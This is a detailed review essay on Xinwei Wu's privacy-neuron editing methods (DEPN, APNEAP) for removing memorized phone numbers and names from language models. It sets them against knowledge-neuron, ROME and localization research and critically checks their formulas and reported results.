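# Xinwei Wu's privacy neurons and the debate over locating and editing knowledge in language models

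## How facts came to be located and edited in language models, 2021–2022

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text, which sometimes includes people's names, phone numbers and private messages. Xinwei Wu, a researcher at Tianjin University, works on removing such data from a model after training. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed finding the "privacy neurons" behind a leak and switching them off. They edit the trained model because leaks are often discovered only after training, when it is too late to clean the training data, and retraining even part of the model takes a lot of computation. A keyword filter on the output takes little computation but leaves the memorized text inside the model. Wu's approach builds on work from 2021 and 2022 in which researchers tried to find where a model stores a fact and to change it there.

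The memorization problem is older than today's large models. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a single sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a small network to predict the text one character at a time. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number. The network had only about 600,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), too few to store the dataset by rote, and they had taken care not to overtrain it. Standard precautions such as stopping training early did not prevent memorization in their experiments. Differential privacy did, but it reduced performance somewhat. This method adds noise during training to put a proven limit on how much any one example can affect the model.

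### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward layer (also called an MLP layer) then processes each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that they work roughly like a lookup table:

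$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector that represents the text so far. The layer takes the inner product of $x$ with each row of the matrix $K$, called a key, and then applies the function $f$, which in the simplest case turns negative results into zero. The result for row $i$ is $m_i$, the activation of neuron $i$. Each neuron has an output vector $v_i$, its "value", and the layer adds these vectors together, weighted by the activations. A neuron with zero activation contributes nothing, so the obvious way to switch a neuron off is to set its activation to zero.

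To test the idea, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. The evidence on the output vectors is weaker. From layer 11 upwards, a neuron's output vector began to give higher scores to the word that followed its top passage, but that word was the vector's top prediction in at most about 3.5% of cases, though this is still far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

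In the same paper, a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it. So even on the key-value view, a layer's prediction usually combines the contributions of many neurons, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to edit single neurons. The view was still in use in 2025, when *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared these neurons with the features that sparse autoencoders extract. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into readable parts.

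### Measuring memorization

Wu's experiments use three measures, one for each kind of private text. For phone numbers the measure is exposure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced. An auditor lists every sequence that could have stood in the secret's place, sorts the list by the probability the model gives each one, and notes the rank of the true secret:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true one})$$

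Suppose the training data contained the sentence "Maria's door code is 4071". If the true code ranks fifth among the 10,000 possible four-digit codes, its exposure is 13.3 − 2.3 = 11 bits. At rank one, its exposure would be 13.3 bits, the maximum. At rank 5,000 it would be 1 bit, about what one would expect for a code that never appeared in training. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

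Exposure values depend on the number of candidates, so 11 bits means something different for a door code than for a ten-digit phone number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses the measure, repeats this caution, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies exposure to models that predict people's movements. High exposure also doesn't mean that the secret will appear in ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues planted a nine-digit number that ranked first among a billion candidates, but the model's most likely first digit after the prompt was 0, not the 2 that began the planted number. An attacker who searches more cleverly, or who already has the first few digits, can still recover the number.

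Wu and colleagues use the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for names. A name usually spans several tokens, the words or word pieces that a model handles one at a time. To calculate the MRR, they divide 1 by the model's rank for each correct token and average the results. A two-token name with ranks 1 and 4 has an MRR of (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. The highest possible MRR is 1.

For whole sentences, researchers use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8. If perplexity rises on ordinary text after an edit, the edit has damaged the model, while a rise on private text means that the edit has made the model forget that text.

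### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started from the key-value view and asked which neurons express a particular fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Their version had 12 layers, with 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They represented each fact as a triplet, such as (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku), and tested the model on a sentence with the last item missing, such as "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___".

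For each neuron they computed an attribution score with integrated gradients, an existing technique for explaining a network's outputs. Let $\bar{w}$ be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt and $P(w)$ the probability of the right answer when the experimenter fixes the activation at $w$. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar{w}}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

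In practice this means raising the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 equal steps, measuring at each step how sensitive the answer's probability is to a small further change, and averaging the results. A single measurement at the normal activation could mislead, because a small change there can have little effect even if the neuron matters a lot. For a single neuron, the exact integral is $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off. If the right answer has a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.24 without the neuron, the score is 0.06. The score doesn't directly measure the effect of switching off several neurons together, which is what editing involves.

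High-scoring neurons may respond to the wording of a prompt and have little to do with the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore refined their selection with a dataset that had several differently worded templates for each relation. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored above a threshold (0.3 times the highest score, in the 2021 version). They then kept only the neurons selected for more than half of the prompts about the same fact.

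Dai and colleagues revised their paper before its conference publication in 2022. In the published version, the procedure leaves an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowers the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling them raises it by 31%. The first version had 5.99 neurons per fact and larger effects, a 37% fall and a 46% rise, while the probability of unrelated facts changed by less than half a percent.

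Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences collected from the web. The average activation was 0.451 on sentences that mentioned both items of a fact and 0.020 on sentences that mentioned only the first. Among sentences that mentioned both Baku and Azerbaijan, the ones calling Baku the capital activated the neurons far more than one about the time of sunrise. This is decent evidence that the neurons track the relation as well as the names, but it is less clear that each neuron belongs to only one fact. In the 2021 version's examples, neuron 1122 of layer 10 is listed for both Azerbaijan's capital and the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik.

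Dai and colleagues tried to update facts by subtracting the vector for the old answer from the output vectors of each fact's knowledge neurons and adding the vector for the new answer. This worked in 34.4% of cases. The same operation on randomly chosen neurons never worked, so the choice of neurons made a difference.

The erasure experiment is the direct precursor to Wu's work. Dai and colleagues chose four relations because they express sensitive personal information, such as place of birth, and tried to remove each relation entirely from BERT. In the 2022 version, they zeroed only 20 neurons per relation. The effect was selective for place of birth, where perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%.

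BERT could hardly state people's birthplaces even before the edit, though. Its starting perplexity of 1,450 is what a model would have if it spread its probability evenly over 1,450 words. In the 2021 version, which reported accuracy, BERT gave the right birthplace 2.62% of the time before the edit and 1.08% after. Relations that BERT did express are better evidence. Accuracy fell from 43% to 26% on country of citizenship and from 32% to 13% on work location, so a good deal of the information survived. (In that version the edit overwrote the neurons' output vectors with the vector for an unknown word, and erasing work location raised perplexity on other relations by about 14%.) The test facts also concerned public figures, as stand-ins for private individuals, and the edit targeted a whole category of knowledge, whereas a privacy request would normally concern one person's data.

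Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only relational facts, and only with fill-in-the-blank queries, though much text expresses facts less directly. Most important for privacy, every answer was a single word. A phone number or full name spans several tokens, so a method that scores one token at a time doesn't directly apply to it.

The paper drew early interest among AI safety researchers. Evan Hubinger, in a forum post also titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, called it probably the most exciting machine learning paper he had read that year. A sceptical commenter pointed out that removing the neurons left most of the right answer's probability intact, and that the evidence for updating facts consisted of three examples. Hubinger later called the reply reasonable. The success rate and the random-neuron comparison in the 2022 version partly answer the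 second objection, but not the first.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the same question with a different localization method and a different kind of edit. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters and predicts the next word. Their localization method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

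1. In the clean run, the experimenter records all the internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one clean state back at a chosen layer and token and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

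Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues tested feed-forward and attention layers separately at that token, feed-forward layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes its name. They did not trace this recall to a single layer, however. The 6.6 points came from restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at once, and restoring just one did almost nothing.

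They then built an editor, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first records the activations in the chosen layer at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several preceding texts. This is the key, $k_*$. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that would lead the model to answer "Paris" while leaving its general description of the subject alone. Finally it changes the layer's second matrix $W$ so that the key produces the new output:

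$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025). The matrix $C$ summarizes the activations that Wikipedia text produces in the layer, and $\Lambda$ depends on the gap between the old output and the new one. Together they give the change that inserts the new association exactly while disturbing the others as little as possible. ROME treats the activations of the whole layer as one key, whereas Dai's method picks out individual neurons.

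Meng and colleagues tested the editing methods on false statements to which the model initially assigned a low probability. The first two columns below give the percentage of cases in which the new, false answer became more probable than the true one. The last column gives the percentage in which the model kept the correct answer for similar subjects.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
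|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Knowledge-neuron editing had little effect on the model. This was a hard test for the method, since Dai and colleagues had developed it on BERT, and Meng and colleagues ran another group's reimplementation at its default settings. But Meng and colleagues also found that the two localization methods disagreed about where the facts were: integrated gradients gave scattered maps on GPT-2 XL, without the mid-layer pattern that causal tracing showed.

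Meng and colleagues also used tracing to choose where ROME makes its edit. They picked layer 18 because it was at the centre of the feed-forward layers' causal effect. When they tried other layers and tokens, edits generalized best at around the same layer, which they took as confirmation that the facts were stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which challenged the inference from tracing to editing, reports that the default for GPT-J, a larger model, is layer 6, also chosen from averaged tracing results. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can store the fact, but not that the model had stored it there.

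ROME was a research tool that edited one fact at a time by replacing the old answer with a new one. An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Someone who wants a phone number erased has no replacement in mind, and making another number more probable is not enough. If an edit moved the true number from first to second place among all possible numbers, it would pass ROME's test, but the number's exposure would fall by exactly one bit.

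## Wu's methods for finding and switching off privacy neurons, 2022–2024

Before turning to neurons, Wu worked on differential privacy. *Adaptive Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Wu, Gong and Xiong, 2022) assumed that private text is rare. Its method used a pretrained model's perplexity to estimate how rare each batch of training text was, and added less noise to more common batches. At one noise setting, this lowered perplexity from 7,583 under the standard method to 4,426, compared with 257 for a model trained without noise. The standard method protected a planted ID number slightly better.

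DEPN, which Wu and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in 2023, starts from a model that has already memorized private text. A detector scores each neuron for its part in producing the text, and an editor sets the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. When there are many texts to remove, an aggregator combines the neuron scores from all of them.

### Scoring a text of several tokens

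Dai's score covers only one token, whereas the probability of a whole phone number is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Wu and colleagues set out to score each neuron's effect on this product, but the formula they arrived at simply adds up Dai's score for the separate tokens:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\bar{w}}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P_i\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

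The symbols are those of Dai's formula, with $P_i$ as the probability of the $i$-th private token.

The step from the product to the sum is a mistake. The product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w} \prod_{i} P_i = \sum_{i} \frac{\partial P_i}{\partial w} \prod_{j \neq i} P_j$$

so each token's gradient should be multiplied by the probabilities of all the other tokens, and DEPN's formula leaves these factors out. Suppose a private text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the whole text a probability of 0.09. One neuron raises the first probability by 0.05, and another raises the second by 0.05. Both get the same score from the sum. But the first neuron adds only 0.005 to the probability of the whole text, while the second adds 0.045.

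DEPN therefore underrates neurons that support the tokens the model is least sure of, although these tokens do most to determine whether the model outputs the whole number. Using logarithms would have avoided the problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The score is still a reasonable rough guide to which neurons matter for each token, and Wu used it again in 2024.

In the aggregator, each private text votes for neurons according to their scores, and DEPN switches off the neurons with the most votes. Dai and colleagues also kept neurons that recurred across prompts, but their prompts all expressed the same fact. DEPN's votes come from different people's data, so the method favours neurons that many private texts share and may miss a neuron that matters for only one phone number. The selected neurons may have more to do with writing phone numbers in emails than with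 any particular person's number.

### Results on the Enron emails

Wu and colleagues tested DEPN on emails from Enron, an energy company whose correspondence US regulators published during an investigation. They fine-tuned BERT on the emails for 20 passes through the data, then chose 20 phone numbers and 20 names that it had memorized, and 100 randomly selected sentences. They compared the edited model with the unedited one, a model trained under differential privacy, and a BERT not trained on the emails.

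| Model | Perplexity on held-out emails | Exposure of phone numbers (bits) | Perplexity on private sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the emails | 25.23 | 1.58 | 10.05 |
| Fine-tuned, unedited | 3.07 | 15.74 | 2.30 |
| Fine-tuned, then DEPN | 3.11 | 9.78 | 3.67 |
| Differential privacy | 5.43 | 3.12 | 8.82 |

The edit barely worsened the model's predictions of ordinary emails and took less than 5% of the time needed for fine-tuning. Differential privacy took 81% longer than ordinary fine-tuning and worsened the predictions much more, but it protected the phone numbers far better.

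The exposure figures are easier to judge as ranks. Wu and colleagues did not state how many candidate numbers they used. If there were ten million, enough for every seven-digit number, a number with the average exposure would rank roughly 180th in the unedited model, 11,400th after the edit and 3.3 millionth in the model not trained on the emails. A different number of candidates would change these ranks but not their ratios. The edit moved the number down the list by a factor of about 60, which is a real reduction but far short of the factor of about 18,000 for the model not trained on the emails.

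The results for names are hard to interpret because the reported MRR values, which fell from 1.21 to 1.15, are above the metric's maximum of 1. The results for larger models are more encouraging. On BERT-large, switching off 400 neurons lowered exposure from 18.10 to 7.63 bits and raised perplexity only from 2.93 to 2.98.

### Random neurons, reworded prompts and larger batches

As a control, Wu and colleagues switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This lowered exposure from 15.54 to 12.48 bits, compared with 10.75 for neurons chosen by Dai's single-token score and 9.78 for those chosen by DEPN. The choice of neurons matters, but random deletion achieved about half of DEPN's reduction and left perplexity unchanged at 3.07. Memorized digits seem more fragile than the model's general ability to predict emails.

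This is weaker evidence for localization than Dai and colleagues had when they updated facts, because editing random neurons never worked in that experiment. But erasing information is easier than updating it, since almost any disturbance can push a long string of digits down a ranking. A stricter control would have drawn its random neurons from the same layers as the privacy neurons. By the sixth pass through the emails, about 80% of the privacy neurons were in BERT's upper layers, and the paper doesn't specify where the random ones were.

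The edit's effect also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues took phone numbers that followed "Contact me at" in the training emails and tried to extract them with six prompts. With the original wording, exposure fell by 22%, from 12.52 to 9.77 bits. Changing only the punctuation or dropping "at" made little difference. With prompts worded quite differently, exposure fell by only 1.5% to 4%. "My phone number is" gave an exposure of 12.96 bits after the edit, higher than the 12.52 bits the original wording gave before it. Wu and colleagues counted this experiment as evidence of robustness because exposure fell for every prompt. A more natural conclusion is that DEPN mostly weakened the link between one phrase and the numbers, and that an attacker could get around the edit by rephrasing the prompt.

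The language of the prompt has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025), Dong, Yang and colleagues applied DEPN to newer Llama and Qwen models that they had fine-tuned on invented personal data in English. The MRR of the private data fell by 23.2% when they asked in English, but by only 10.0% to 13.8% when they asked in French, Spanish, German, Japanese or Chinese. They also pointed out that prompts such as "My phone number is" don't name anyone, so these prompts can't test whether a model connects a number with its owner.

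DEPN also became less effective as the number of targets grew:

| Phone numbers targeted | Neurons switched off | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 500 | 12.46 | 10.47 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.81 |

The larger batches started from lower exposure, so their exposure had less room to fall. Still, 8 bits is well above the 1.58 bits of the model that never saw the emails, and the edit to 1,000 numbers did the most damage while giving almost no protection. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended DEPN for small numbers of leaks. Wu published the code in *DEPN for BERT* (flamewei123, 2023) and advised users to sample 20 to 200 private items, since too small a sample would give unrepresentative neurons.

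### The privacy seesaw

An edit can also affect private data that nobody targeted. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, using the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After they fine-tuned it on the Enron emails, 93 of the 27,450 phone numbers had an exposure above 15 bits, their threshold for memorization. A developer would probably discover only some of these, so they ran DEPN on the 22 numbers with exposure above 20 bits and then measured all the others.

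| Phone numbers | Count | Exposure before | Exposure after | Fell | Rose | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 22 | 22.36 | 12.47 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| All memorized, including the targets | 93 | 16.13 | 11.85 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Not memorized | 27,357 | 8.62 | 8.28 | 22,901 | 977 | 3,479 |

Most numbers became safer, including most of the memorized numbers outside the target set, which fits the idea that DEPN finds neurons shared by many phone numbers. But 977 of the unmemorized numbers, or 3.6%, became more exposed. Wu and colleagues called this the privacy seesaw. (The starting average of 16.13 for the memorized numbers can't be right if all of them exceed 15 and the 22 targets average 22.36, since the average would then be at least 16.7. Another table in the paper gives 18.13.)

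How much the seesaw matters depends on how far exposure rose for those 977 numbers, which the paper doesn't report. A rise from 8 to 9 bits would make little practical difference, while a rise past 15 bits would create a new leak. The paper also doesn't compare editing privacy neurons with editing random ones. Any disturbance to a model would probably raise the exposure of some of the 27,357 numbers, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to editing privacy neurons.

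Wu and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that the targeted data represent too little of the private data. When they used all 93 memorized numbers to locate neurons, none of the 93 became more exposed, but 842 of the unmemorized numbers still did, so this cause explains only a small part of the effect. The second is that DEPN edits too few neurons. With a little over 10 neurons switched off, 36 of the 93 memorized numbers became more exposed. With more than 400 switched off, 6 did. With more than 2,500, none did, but perplexity on ordinary emails had risen from 8.83 to 16.74.

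### APNEAP's synthetic data and steering vector

In response, Wu and colleagues proposed Augmented Privacy Neuron Editing via Activation Patching (APNEAP), which addresses both causes. To widen the target data, they gave each known private text to GPT-4 and asked for imitations. This sends the leaked data to another company's model, which could be a problem in a real privacy case. They then used DEPN's formula to score neurons on the mixture of real and synthetic texts, and selected those that scored above about 10% of the highest score on more than half of the texts.

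To edit more neurons with less damage, they replaced zeroing with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. For each private text they made a desensitized copy, for example by replacing a phone number with zeros. They ran both versions through the model and averaged the differences in the selected neurons' activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{private}} - h_i^{\text{desensitized}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = h + 10\,v$$

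As printed, the edit has the wrong sign for its purpose. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.8 on the private texts and 0.5 on the desensitized copies. Then $v$ is 0.3, and adding ten times $v$ moves an activation of 0.8 to 3.8, further from the desensitized value. Subtracting it moves the activation in the right direction, but to −2.2, far below 0.5. So even with the sign corrected, the edit does much more than make activations on private prompts resemble those on harmless ones.

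Wu and colleagues compared the methods on phone numbers, email addresses and hospital reports whose masked personal details they had replaced with invented ones. The table gives MRR as a percentage, and its perplexities come from the phone-number experiment.

| Model | Perplexity | Phone numbers, exposure | Email addresses, MRR | Hospital reports, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.83 | 16.13 | 88.47 | 82.77 |
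| DEPN | 9.87 | 11.85 | 84.83 | 75.92 |
| Differential privacy | 11.36 | 10.45 | 74.83 | 68.15 |
| APNEAP | 8.92 | 9.23 | 71.55 | 64.39 |
| Retrained without the private data | 9.03 | 3.44 | 39.47 | 51.68 |

APNEAP did better than DEPN and differential privacy on every measure here. For phone numbers, it took 0.7 hours, compared with 68 hours for retraining. Wu and colleagues wrote that its results were comparable to or even better than those of the retrained model. That is true for perplexity, but these figures don't support it for privacy. The gap of 5.8 bits between 9.23 and 3.44 means the true phone number ranked about 55 times higher in the edited model than in the retrained one.

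Stronger edits closed the gap. Steering more than 2,500 neurons lowered the exposure of the memorized numbers to 2.71 bits at a perplexity of 10.20, a much better balance between privacy and model performance than zeroing a similar number. It is less certain how much the standard edit damaged the model. For steering just over 400 neurons, the same table gives a perplexity of 9.92, but the paper elsewhere reports a perplexity of 8.92 with the same exposure of 9.23. If 9.92 is correct, steering these neurons damaged the model about as much as DEPN did.

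Most of APNEAP's improvement came from steering. Adding synthetic data to DEPN lowered exposure only from 11.85 to 11.72 bits, while replacing zeroing with steering lowered it to 9.44. With both changes, exposure was 9.23, and none of the 93 memorized numbers became more exposed. Wu and colleagues took this as a solution to the seesaw, but they did not report retesting the 27,357 unmemorized numbers, where they had found almost all of the increases in exposure.

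The appendix tests a single phone number. After the edit, its exposure fell from 33.22 to 13.28 bits with the original prompt and was between 10.11 and 13.76 bits with three other wordings. The paper doesn't give exposures for those three wordings before the edit, so one can't tell how much of the low exposure with those wordings came from the edit and how much from the change of prompt.

In a Yale class project, described in a December 2025 blog post by djdumpling, three students tested how much the direction of APNEAP's steering vector matters. They applied APNEAP to 759 neurons in GPT-Neo-1.3B, using a vector with the opposite sign to Wu's printed formula. MRR fell by 43.2% and exposure by 30.6%. When they added random noise to the same neurons instead, MRR fell by 42.9% and exposure by 43.6%, although perplexity rose by 7.9%, compared with 5.2% for the steering vector. They concluded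 that finding the right neurons matters more than choosing the direction. However, they didn't add noise to randomly chosen neurons, the comparison needed to support that conclusion. They also measured perplexity on the passages that contained the private data, so the increase combines damage to the model with forgetting of those passages.

Wu's later work with Xiong at Tianjin includes a study of features rather than neurons. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the features that make a model begin translating, and cited the hypothesis that a single neuron often encodes several distinct concepts. In a small Gemma model, they narrowed 1,004 candidates to 45 features. Switching off the selected features in one layer raised the rate of unfaithful translations by 48 percentage points, while switching off candidates that scored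 low on their selection measure had a negligible effect. The study concerns a general skill and doesn't test whether such features would isolate one person's phone number better than neurons do.

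## Does knowing where data is stored help to remove it? Tests from 2023 to 2026

ROME and DEPN both find the part of the model that holds the information, then edit that part. In 2023, researchers began testing whether the first step helps with the second, and the results suggest that this depends a lot on the kind of edit. An editor that only switches neurons off needs a good location, while one that trains the model towards a chosen result can often succeed at a random location.

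### Causal tracing and edit success

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate how much the feed-forward layers at each depth contributed to the answer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine layers one at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved, so raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.82 would score 0.8.

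Edits did not work better at layers with a large tracing effect, although they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 changed many facts that tracing had placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

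The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variance is therefore probably between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But tracing was also a poor guide on paraphrased prompts, where edits succeeded less uniformly. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 points. The main result also held for the 74 facts that tracing placed in only a few layers, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing feed-forward outputs, a method closer to DEPN's.

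They also tested erasure, the variant closest to Wu's task, in which the edit lowers the probability of the right answer without substituting another. They used 489 facts whose right answer had a probability of at least 2%. Tracing added between 0 and 0.3 points to the explained variance, depending on the editing method. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, it added at most 3.2 points, in a task designed to mimic causal tracing. In that task, the edit has to make the model give the right answer even though noise obscures the subject's name.

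Their explanation, which they offer only as a hypothesis, is that a transformer accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so one would expect it to matter where information enters.

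It isn't clear how far these results apply to Wu's methods. Hase and colleagues studied whole layers, causal localization methods and short facts, while Wu scores single neurons by their gradients and targets verbatim text. The edits also differ, which probably matters more. ROME searches for whatever output will produce the new answer, whereas DEPN can only set activations to zero. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) argued that switching neurons off allows so little freedom that the edit must target the right ones, while a gradient-based edit could succeed even at a badly chosen location.

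DEPN's random-neuron control gives more direct evidence about Wu's method than the GPT-J experiments do. In that control, the choice of neurons accounted for about half of the reduction in exposure.

### Neurons shared by related texts

Chang and colleagues built two benchmarks to test localization methods, including integrated gradients, which both Dai and Wu used to score neurons. For the first, they planted the information themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. They trained a separate copy of the model on each sentence, letting only a random 0.1% of the feed-forward output vectors change. They then tested whether each localization method could identify the neurons corresponding to those vectors.

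When the methods could select only as many neurons as the experimenters had used, integrated gradients found 54% of those neurons in the smallest model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but only 14% to 29% in three larger models. Random guessing would find 0.1%. Hard Concrete, the best method overall, found 46% to 56%. It learns a mask over all the neurons together, whereas integrated gradients scores each neuron separately.

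The second benchmark used passages that models had memorized during their original training, such as licence terms, poems and contact details. Chang and colleagues located neurons for one passage, switched off the top 0.5% in every layer but the lowest, and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly. Accuracy started near 100%. These are the changes for Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, in percentage points:

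| Neurons switched off | Target passage | Other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |

This is good evidence that localization finds something real. It is much clearer than the result of DEPN's control, although Wu also switched off about 0.5% of the neurons (200 of the 36,864 in BERT). The difference is probably due in part to the use of different measures. Exposure falls whenever the true phone number drops in a ranking, while token accuracy falls only when a wrong token becomes more likely than the right one. A random disturbance can therefore easily lower exposure without lowering token accuracy.

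But neither method isolated a single passage. When Chang and colleagues used Hard Concrete to remove one mailing address from GPT-2 XL, the model also lost much of other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another in the same way. Chang and colleagues left open whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If it does, switching off neurons can't remove one address without damaging others, however good the localization. DEPN's voting, which favours shared neurons, would make this worse when one person asks for their data to be removed.

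Two other results from Chang and colleagues also matter for Wu's methods. Switching off neurons across 47 layers erased far more of a passage than switching off the same number of neurons in one layer, so models seem to spread memorized text over many layers. When they ranked neurons by the damage from removing each one alone, the top-ranked neurons weren't the best set to remove together. Wu's scores probably have the same weakness.

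Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai's procedure for finding knowledge neurons to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a word such as "those" agrees with its noun. In BERT, the procedure found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". It therefore locates grammatical number as readily as it locates facts such as a country's capital. Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of words but had only a limited effect on which word BERT chose.

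Niu and colleagues set two more tests for edited facts. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. And an edit that changes who treats a toothache should also change the answer for "tooth pain". Edits made with ROME failed both tests. Niu's team concluded that feed-forward layers store patterns in how tokens occur together, which they don't count as knowledge.

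This objection weakens Wu's argument less than Dai's, because a memorized phone number is a pattern of tokens, and removing it doesn't require the neurons to contain knowledge about anyone. The idea of stored patterns also fits DEPN's weak protection against reworded prompts, since an edit may weaken one pattern and leave others intact.

### Learned masks and categories of private data

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, looked for privacy neurons with the same kind of learned mask as Hard Concrete. The mask gives each neuron a value close to 0 (off) or 1 (on). They trained it to make personal details less probable while keeping ordinary text predictable, with a penalty on the number of neurons switched off. They used GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and took their text from the Enron emails and cases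 from the European Court of Human Rights. The masks covered both attention and feed-forward layers, and the share of privacy neurons was highest in the feed-forward layers.

On the Enron data, the mask reduced the smaller model's accuracy on private tokens from 45.8% to 5.6%, while accuracy on other text fell only from 55.6% to 52.4%. The mask worked less well on the court cases, where accuracy on private tokens fell from 31.9% to 18.1% and accuracy on other text fell from 59.1% to 50.2%. Removing nearly all the memorized details from the court data would have required switching off about 3.5% of the neurons, but general accuracy began to fall once the mask covered more than 2%. The researchers compared the mask with several other privacy methods, but not with DEPN.

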